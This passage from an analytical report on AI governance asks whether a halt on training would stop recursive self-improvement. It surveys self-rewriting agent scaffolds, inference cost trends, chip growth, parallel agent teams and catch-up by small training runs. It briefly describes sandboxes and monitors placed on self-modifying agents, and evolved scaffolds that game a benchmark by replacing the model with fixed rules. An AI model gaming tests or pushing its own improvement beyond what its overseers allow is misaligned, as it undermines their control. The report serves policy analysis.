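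φ may also shrink as the easy gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end when AI has improved the parts it can improve and the remaining parts hold everything back. This is Amdahl's law again: if AI can speed up only half of a computation, the whole can never run more than twice as fast. Some programs are also close to their ceiling already. One that runs at 50% of the hardware's full speed can only get twice as fast.

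A φ above the threshold on the first day of a halt therefore wouldn't guarantee a runaway loop. If such limits capped research effort at eight times its starting level in the worked example, progress would then slow as it does with fixed researchers, though it would be about 3.5 times as fast at any given level of software. However, METR doesn't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration when training continues.

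Finally, φ may differ by type of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run or getting better performance from existing ones, and less with new model designs. A strict halt would still allow the first two kinds of improvement, so φ could start higher than the usual mix of discoveries would suggest. Laboratories would probably raise it further by moving their automated researchers off prohibited training methods. But concentrating on fewer kinds of improvement might exhaust them sooner, and the estimates of r, which come from training efficiency, may not apply to them. Better scaffolds, cheaper copies and small training runs could each have a different φ and a different threshold.

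## Improving the software around an unchanged model

Even a strict halt on training would leave laboratories free to rewrite scaffolds, the software around a model. An agent can edit its own scaffold and then use the edited version to make the next edit. Researchers have built such agents since 2023, and in 2026 several groups tested whether the improvements compound. Their papers usually call the scaffold a "harness".

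### How an agent rewrites its own scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe the best-known system. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Proofs like that are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It began with a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a deliberately simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round then had five steps:

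1. Choose a version. The system kept an archive of earlier agents and picked one, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Propose a change. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test and suggested a new feature, such as a tool that replaces a few lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. Make the change. The agent wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent with the same weights.
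4. Test it. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the best agents attempted another 140.
5. Keep it or discard it. Working agents joined the archive, and later rounds could start from them.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Besides using the better editing tool, it now made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had another model pick the best one.

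The simplest form of this loop keeps a change only if the score rises. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept lower-scoring agents in an archive, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. The score dipped twice in the line of versions leading to its best agent. Without the archive, when every round had to build on the latest working version, the system reached only 23% on SWE-bench.

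Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simpler rule, in which the highest-rated version so far always makes the next change. Half of the rating came from an agent's test score, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. Over 15 rounds, the share of 50 SWE-bench tasks that the agent solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven, with 47% solved after round 9, 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14, though some of that variation is noise because there were only 50 tasks. Each task also had a five-minute limit, so some of the rise came from faster file editing, and the first version scored lower than the same model could have with more time.

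The 15 rounds cost about $7,000, and a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. A large AI company could afford thousands of such runs during a halt without needing a training computer. Both teams added controls. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, and kept a record of every change. The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing from it. In the other system, a separate model checked the working agent every 30 seconds and could cancel its work if it got stuck or drifted from the task.

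SWE-bench has since lost its value as a measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The training exposure matters less when one frozen model is compared with itself, since it has memorized the same problems before and after. But a better scaffold could still help the model use what it has memorized. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it, so the gain on that benchmark is reassuring.

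### What a higher score measures

A scaffold can raise a test score without making the model better at research. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates three sources of higher scores: overfitting, where the scaffold suits only the tasks used to develop it; extra computing on each task; and real improvement that carries over to new tasks. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, some of the evolved scaffolds overfit so much that they stopped calling the model and produced the answers from fixed rules.

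*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two uses of extra computing, repeated attempts and revisions to the scaffold. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and gave each method the same budget of five attempts per task. Three models with the starting scaffold solved an average of 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt. The average rose to 72.3% when each model made five separate attempts and picked the answer it judged best, but was 67.4% when the models spent the budget on revising the scaffold.

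When tests showed which answers were right, five separate attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks. The evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, or 79.0% if a success in any of the five rounds counted. So most of the apparent benefit of evolving a scaffold came from trying several times. The evolved scaffolds were also of limited use on new tasks.

Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, adapting the scaffold to each game did 80% better than repeatedly refining the play with a fixed scaffold. On another set of games, it did 11% better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the games being hard, unfamiliar and full of detailed feedback. AI research is also hard and often unfamiliar, but its feedback usually comes more slowly. The test also ran for only five rounds, and the method may need dozens.

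Even a gain that carries over to new tasks may not come from better thinking. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), an evolved scaffold raised a small model's average score by 0.143 on the tasks used for development and by 0.133 on new ones, so there was little overfitting. But more than half of the gain came from the model delivering a plan more often, 88% of the time instead of 59%. On development tasks where it delivered a plan with both the original and the evolved scaffold, the score rose by only 0.011. An automated researcher would benefit from finishing more often, but it can't improve further in this way once it finishes every time.

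### Whether a better agent is better at improving agents

Progress compounds only if a better scaffold also makes the agent better at improving scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that it does. The full system, in which improved agents propose further changes, went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. When the original agent proposed every change, the score still reached 39%. So 19 of the 30 points gained did not require recursion, and at most 11 came from it. The full system also produced fewer broken agents, with 51% of new versions still able to edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent proposed every change.

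These agents were tested on coding and improved themselves by rewriting code, so practice at the test was also practice at self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², that comes closer to AI research. AIDE² rewrites an agent whose tasks are training small models to reach a target, finding better methods for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. Every version of the agent gets the same dollar budget, so it can't score higher by spending more. AIDE² grades each version on data that the agent never sees.

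In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The team then tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Staff-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests, contest rating | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
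| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests, percentile from 0 to 1 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research, improvement in % | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvements carried over, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. But most of the gain came in the first 47 steps. After that, only the programming contests showed a clear further improvement, and it was smaller than the earlier one.

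The main run was also less recursive than it sounds, because the improved agents never did the rewriting. The staff-built agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all the changes to agents that used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues put the agent from step 47 in charge of rewriting and compared it with the staff-built agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the staff-built agent, but the runs varied so much that the team considers the result inconclusive.

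In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a clearer improvement in the ability to improve. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent could also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The system first practised on judging research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. The team then stopped the resulting improver from changing and had it develop an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, that agent's accuracy had risen from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver made no progress. Transferring the improver without the agent it had developed for the earlier tasks worked almost as well, reaching 0.62.

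The starting accuracy of 0 exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Some of what the better improver had learned may have been how to get such basics right. Its advantage also didn't last. When the whole system could keep rewriting itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.64 starting with the practised improver and 0.61 starting from scratch, a statistically insignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

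There is also evidence that skill at writing scaffolds depends little on general ability. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models of very different strength write updated prompts, memories and reusable instructions for the same agents. The gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. Updates from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. If a much stronger model doesn't write noticeably better updates, an agent made slightly stronger by a new scaffold probably won't either.

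That experiment left out changes to tools and to the code that controls the agent, where the model's ability may matter more. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process while it ran. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium-strength one.

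Other work also suggests that the easiest gains come first. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) let a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its scaffold for a set of games. The model improved consistently on the moderately difficult games, but further redesign had limited benefit on the others. *Co-Harness* (2026) trained the weights along with the scaffold, and the gains still fell from 15.0 points in the first round to 5.4 in the second.

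Later coding systems have scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. But those systems used different models, so the scores don't show how much a single model's results can improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scored 56.7%, guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A high test score therefore isn't enough for an agent to be chosen to make the next improvement.

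Test scores that level off are weaker evidence of a limit on improvement than they seem, because no score can exceed 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that if quality has a fixed maximum, the gains from repeated revision must shrink towards zero. Research has no such maximum, so an agent might keep getting better at it after its test scores have stopped rising.

A better scaffold seems to make an agent somewhat better at improving scaffolds, mostly by helping it make fewer mistakes and reach the same result sooner. None of the experiments lasted longer than a few weeks or showed gains that grow from round to round. None measured research output in a way that would show whether scaffolds alone could lift pass-through above the threshold of 1/r. A strict halt would also make such experiments harder. For example, AIDE² selects its agents partly by how well they train small models,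 which the halt would forbid.

### Better scaffolds compared with new models

New models have been improving much faster than any of these scaffolds. METR measures this progress by a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. In early 2026 the online analysis *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but none had occurred by November.

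A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't simply replace an employee for that long. Most of the tasks used to measure time horizons are in software, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, so the human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer, not of someone who knows the project. The estimates are also imprecise. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had a measured human time. But at the current pace, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months, so errors of that size hardly affect the trend.

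Nobody seems to have published time horizons for one frozen model over a year of scaffold improvements. That would be the most useful comparison for judging a halt, and a laboratory could make it by running METR's tasks on an old model with each new scaffold. The existing comparisons use ordinary benchmarks, and their results conflict.

Lin and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than the scaffold. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, no model gained more than 7 points from an evolved scaffold, while Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3-235B started 36 points apart. Scaffolds helped mid-ability models most. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Qwen3-32B loaded the scaffold's instructions only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. Opus may have gained little because its score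 was already near the maximum.

The results for AIDE² are more favourable to scaffolds. On the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the evolved scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting one. Each had a budget of $20 per run, which favours a cheap model because it can make more attempts. On the machine-learning contests, the evolved scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

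In the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, improvements to the scaffold and the model reinforced each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the starting scaffold, no more than its predecessor, but 59.5% with the scaffold that had evolved around that predecessor. But a scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot around OpenAI's o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one percentage point each.

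*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed methods that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. For each method, it estimated how much more compute the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than 5 times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times. If software progress makes training three times as efficient each year, 5 and 20 times as much compute correspond to about 1.5 and 2.7 years of progress.

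These gains are large for techniques that can cost less than 1% of the original training, but they overstate what would remain available under a strict halt. The list includes fine-tuning, which a strict halt would rule out, and each estimate applies only to tasks where the technique helps. Models have also changed since 2023. When Robeyns and colleagues tried their self-improving agent on hard mathematics and science questions, it made little progress. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76% before it began improving itself. The agent then added aids to step-by-step reasoning, which the team suspects interrupted a model that had already learned to reason in training. Scaffolds may therefore add less to a 2026 model than they did to a 2023 one, except on long tasks that involve many tools.

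### What years of work on one model could achieve

All of these experiments were short and cheap compared with what laboratories might do if a halt gave them nothing newer to work on. The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argues that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do with enough work. One example is the claim that a strong team could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the computing power used in those models' first large training run. Scher expects most people who worry about AI risk to think this claim is false, but sees no way to disprove it.

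The obvious test would be to spend years getting the most out of one model, but laboratories have no reason to do that. Scher estimates that they use each base model (the product of the first large training run) for a little under a year, and each post-trained version for a few months, before replacing it with something better. The tasks that people care about also change every couple of years. Scher thinks researchers last fully explored a model's abilities with BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of people studied for years. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, only became public in late 2024, and Scher suspects that many other similarly valuable methods remain undiscovered.

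Another participant in the discussion compared this with computer chips. Engineers began putting several processors on one chip only after their usual methods for making a single processor faster had stopped working. Under a halt, researchers might likewise turn to methods they now neglect because training a new model brings larger gains.

One commenter replied that the 95% claim is unclear and may already be true on some definitions. If it means nearly full automation of AI research, the commenter thought researchers could get a fairly good estimate by extending existing trends, though this would take work. But the trends people usually extend, such as time horizons, combine the effects of new models and new scaffolds, and they come from years when nobody stayed with one model for long. A more relevant trend would follow a single old model as its scaffolds improved. The experiments above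 are an early version of this, and so far they show quick gains followed by slower ones.

Scher's argument is also mostly about a looser rule than a strict halt. The methods Scher counts include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a strict halt would ban, and the example allows enough computing for a good deal of both. A strict halt would still allow prompts, scaffolds, more computing per task, and activation steering, in which researchers adjust the signals inside a model while it runs. These remaining methods probably can't improve a model as far, but nobody knows where their limit is, so a government couldn't count on a frozen model staying only as capable as it was when the halt began.

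### The comparison with human researchers

Some people compare frozen weights to human brains, which have changed little biologically in thousands of years. Writing, instruments, mathematics, computers and universities have still made researchers far more productive, so perhaps frozen weights wouldn't hold automated researchers back for long.

The connections in a scientist's brain change over decades of learning, while a model under a strict halt would stay frozen. The human genome has stayed roughly the same, but it is more like a model's design and training method than its weights. A frozen model is closer to an experienced scientist who can no longer form lasting memories and has to look everything up in a notebook.

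Keeping notes helps models to a degree. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the system wrote its own memory without anyone designing one for it. It recorded which earlier version had judged papers most accurately, noted that this version was too harsh, and proposed combining it with a more balanced one. In later rounds, it read these notes and built on them. It also wrote a program to track which changes had led to lasting improvement.

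Adding more notes does not always help. The starting agent in AIDE² put its entire history into many of its prompts, and some runs ended early because the text exceeded what the model could read at once. The evolved agent used short summaries instead, and added up to three of the most common error messages when at least 15% of its recent programs had failed. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about one-fiftieth as long. Since the budget was fixed, shorter prompts also left money for more attempts.

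Automated researchers have a large advantage over people in speed. A student needs years to learn a field, whereas every copy of a model can start using new notes within minutes. Good scientific institutions took centuries to develop, but software agents might try thousands of ways of organising their work in a month. However, a frozen model can only use notes it can understand and follow. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare it to a craftsman whose workshop improves while his hands stay the same. They expect progress to reach a ceiling eventually, but not necessarily to be slow or steady before then.

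The history of human research also suggests that better tools alone aren't enough to maintain the pace of progress. Ideas kept getting harder to find even as researchers got computers, better instruments and the internet. Those tools surely helped, but research kept up its pace largely by adding people. A laboratory under a halt could do something similar by running more copies of its model.

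## Running more and faster copies of the same model

A laboratory can run more copies of a frozen model by reducing the compute each copy needs or by adding chips. Both enlarge the automated workforce during a halt, but only the first is part of the self-improvement loop. When the automated researchers find a way to run on less compute, the laboratory can run more of them to look for further savings, which adds to the pass-through, φ.

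Laboratories could also move chips they already own to research agents. A halt would free the chips used for training, and a company could divert more from serving customers. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Chip purchases can't keep up with monthly doubling for long. Moving chips is also limited, because a company that already gives a tenth of its chips to research agents can run at most ten times as many agents this way.

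### Cheaper running with the same weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving software therefore handles requests in batches, so that one fetch serves the whole batch. According to a Tom's Hardware article on InferenceMax, a benchmark of serving speed, large batches make the best use of a chip but give each user a slower answer. A laboratory using copies of a model as researchers would face the same choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones.

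An agent needs its whole history before each step, including its instructions, the code it has read and the results so far. Caching stores the computer's intermediate calculations for that text, so it only has to process what is new. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, doing this for thousands of agents at once requires software that sends each conversation back to a machine holding its stored calculations. The software must also efficiently move these calculations to ordinary memory or disk when they no longer fit in the chip's fastest memory.

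Neither method changes the weights, and nor does rewriting the low-level code that does the arithmetic. Several other common methods need training, so a strict halt would forbid them. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers can also cut parts out of a model, but they usually have to train it further to repair the damage. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. That would be legal with an existing small model but not with one newly trained for the purpose. Rounding the weights to fewer digits needs no training but does change the weights, so whoever writes the rules for a strict halt would have to decide whether to allow it.

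### How much cheaper one model gets

The best market evidence suggests that a fixed model gets cheaper slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. In month-to-month comparisons of the same model, prices fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, but after adjusting for quality, they fell by about 52% a year. Most of the saving therefore came from better models replacing older ones, which a halt on training would stop.

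The quality-adjusted figure changes a good deal when Zhu leaves out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The 10% figure doesn't depend on benchmark scores, but it measures prices, and developers may leave an old model's price unchanged while the cost of running it falls. Some of the fall may also come from newer chips instead of better software.

Older estimates of growth in running efficiency are much higher. Forethought assumed in 2025 that efficiency doubled about every six months, based partly on an informal analysis in which the cost of a given level of performance halved every 3.6 months. But those figures include gains from switching to a different model. Forethought's example is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model that replaced GPT-3.5 at about the same ability. A strict halt would prevent anyone from training such a replacement.

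These numbers allow a rough guess at φ. If training efficiency improves threefold a year while one model becomes 10% cheaper to run, cheaper running gives a φ of about 0.08. If the running cost halves every year, φ is about 0.39. With the central estimates of r, the threshold lies between 0.53 and 0.83. Reaching even the lower figure would require the cost of running one fixed model to fall about 3.5-fold every year.

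A halt on training would give laboratories a reason to have their automated researchers improve the code that serves their models, which might keep recursive self-improvement going for a while. Faster serving code alone probably couldn't sustain it, because good code already uses much of a chip's maximum speed, but the gains would add to those from better scaffolds.

Researchers could use existing benchmarks to measure how much of the saving comes from software, by following one model on the same machines for a year. InferenceMax repeats its tests every night and tracks the changes. AA-AgentPerf, which Artificial Analysis runs, replays real coding sessions to find how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

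### Growth from new chips

Chips have recently added far more capacity than more efficient ways of running a fixed model seem to. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the number of agents the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Li (2026) describes the index behind this estimate in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, and newer chips have improved more on the first two.

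Suppose research effort grows 4.6 times a year for this reason alone and φ is zero. In the standard growth model, software progress then settles at the pace where the growing workforce exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of S

The growth rate of software is therefore r times that of research effort. With r = 1.2, software improves by a factor of 4.6^1.2, or about 6.2, every year, compared with about three before automation. The table compares this growth with that in the earlier example, where the workforce is fixed, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and research starts at ten times the old pace.

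| Years since start | Software (S), fixed workforce | Pace compared with the old one | Software (S), workforce growing 4.6 times a year | Pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1.5 times | 100 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 144 | 0.8 times | 1,100 | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 306 | 0.6 times | 7,900 | 1.8 times |

In both cases the initial burst fades, but with a growing workforce progress levels off at about 1.7 times its pace before automation. So even a halt that let no discovery reach the researchers might leave research moving faster than before. The recursive loop would still be broken, since progress wouldn't keep accelerating and its pace would depend entirely on the supply of chips.

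A small leak (φ = 0.25) would add to this growth, because each software gain would bring in extra researchers on top of those the new chips bring. Software growth would settle at about 14x a year instead of 6.2x.

The result's weakest assumption is that capacity keeps growing 4.6 times a year, a pace Li expects to fall. Newer chips account for much of the recent rise, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. If capacity to run agents grew 2.5 times a year, software progress would settle at its old pace of three times a year. If factories just kept shipping the same number of the same chips, capacity would grow by a smaller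 percentage each year and research would slow again.

The value of r matters about as much. At 0.7, software would improve by a factor of about 2.9 a year, and at 1.9 by a factor of about 18. The historical estimates of r fit this case better than a loop running on fixed hardware, because computing power was also growing in the years they cover. However, researchers in those years could use the extra computing power to train experimental models, which a strict halt would forbid. The calculation also assumes that research gets a constant share of the world's chips and that companies keep buying chips when they can't train new models.

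At 4.6 times a year, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in three years. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. They project chip supply from shipments of the fast memory that limits production, then multiply it by the number of agents each chip can hold. Agents using the most capable models of late 2026 could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents using cheaper models could work as many hours as 8 billion. These totals cover every use of AI, not just research.

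### Whether many copies can replace better ones

With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 63 times as fast, but the standard model still sets no upper limit on speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers the lack of a limit implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

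Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. For the factory, this could be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. If the technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual model holds. If it improves more slowly, an intelligence explosion comes later or doesn't happen.

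The same limit would apply to growth from new chips during a halt. If coordination improved only enough to double the useful workforce each year, software would end up improving by a factor of about 2.3 a year, however many copies the laboratories ran. But the limit could rise during a halt, because laboratories could keep improving the scaffold, which includes the software that coordinates agents.

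More chips would let a laboratory run more experiments at once but wouldn't shorten any of them, because some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Faster copies of the model would help where thinking is the slow part, so a laboratory might use smaller batches for those steps to speed up each copy. Faster copies would help much less while researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish.

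Copies of one model also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and that the same problem could limit copies of Claude Fable 5 even if each were as smart as Einstein. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones through fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps training as it works, but a strict halt forbids both. Laboratories could still mix models from different developers or give each copy different instructions, but neither would add abilities that all the existing models lack.

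In some ways, copies are easier to organise than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when copies replace humans.

In the largest demonstration so far, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check, in August 2026. They used Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. Anthropic reports that the agents worked largely on their own for 11 days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them.

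The project relied on Prove2Me, a platform for dividing such work. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. Anthropic puts the total output at about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Prove2Me keeps the statements in a single tree that records how the theorems depend on one another, so many agents can work on separate branches. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse earlier work. Prove2Me is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and it worked with copies of a single model.

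Few research problems can be split among agents this well. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the agents' plan followed his proof closely. Agents can use a precisely stated intermediate theorem before anyone has proved it, and Lean rejects faulty proofs without a human having to read them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents showed that they could carry out an enormous known plan, which is different from finding a new one.

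Software work can be divided well among many copies of a model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The agents worked without active human intervention, but a compiler suits this approach because it has a fixed specification and programmers can test it by running what it builds.

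More copies of a model should help a lot with AI research work that a program can check, such as speeding up serving code while keeping the model's output the same. It is less clear how much they would help with choosing which idea to pursue, because that choice often depends on the last experiment and no program can check it in advance. More copies could propose more ideas, but the extra ideas are of limited use if the model can't tell which one is best.

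Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether that limit moves. The suggested problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. A strict halt would forbid that version of the test, so laboratories would have to run it before the halt or choose a problem that needs no training.

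## Smaller training runs and further training of existing models

Better scaffolds and more copies don't change a model's weights. A halt on training runs above a threshold would also leave laboratories two ways to get models that are better at AI research through training. They could train small new models with steadily better methods until one overtook the best existing model, or they could give the existing model more post-training. Small new models would add little until they caught up, which might take years, whereas post-training could help within weeks.

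### When small runs would catch up

Suppose the best model at the start of a halt took 10^27 operations to train, and the rule caps new runs at 10^24, as one proposed international agreement would. A run at the cap uses a thousandth of the computing power, so it can match the older model only when better methods have made training a thousand times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the wait in years is:

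T = ln(1,000) / ln(a)

T is 6.3 years at threefold a year and 3 years at tenfold. Lowering the cap to 10^23 would add only 2.1 years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

These waits assume that training efficiency improves at a steady rate, which might not hold with automated researchers. In the worked example, where research starts at ten times the old pace, a fixed workforce takes 5.6 years to make training a thousand times as efficient because its progress slows after the fast start. If better scaffolds and cheaper copies raise the pass-through (φ) to 0.25, the wait falls to 2.7 years, and at 0.5 it falls to 1.4 years. If φ is zero but new chips let the number of agents grow 4.6 times a year, the wait is just under two years. So gains too small to sustain the self-improvement loop could still shorten the wait until small training runs restart it.

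Until that date, a small model could help only because it costs less to run, or because a laboratory might train it to beat the large model at one kind of research task. After that date, each improvement in training would again produce a model that was better at research, and each cycle of the loop would be quicker. Chips that needed 100 days for 10^27 operations could in principle do 10^24 in under two and a half hours. A run that small couldn't keep so many chips busy, so it might take days, which is still far less than 100. A threshold halt with a fixed cap would therefore interrupt this part of the loop for some years and then let it restart with shorter cycles.

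### How fast training is getting more efficient

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models by performance, date and training compute to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. This covers only pretraining, the first large training run. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put recent progress in pretraining at somewhat under threefold a year. Its guess for overall progress on useful tasks such as software engineering was about 4.5-fold a year, including gains from reinforcement learning and scaffolds.

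Some estimates are much higher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match existing models falls. For each capability level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training compute to date. The average of these trends, using subjective weights, is a 60-fold reduction in compute per year.

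Small runs would have to catch up during a halt. But benchmark scores also reflect post-training, and the trends differ greatly between levels. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, the slopes for three of the levels correspond to gains of 16 to 26 times a year. A commenter found those gains believable as a fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but still thought the method overestimated algorithmic progress.

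Until recently, outsiders had almost no data from inside the leading companies. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any post-training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next one. The tester does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, so a lower loss means better predictions.

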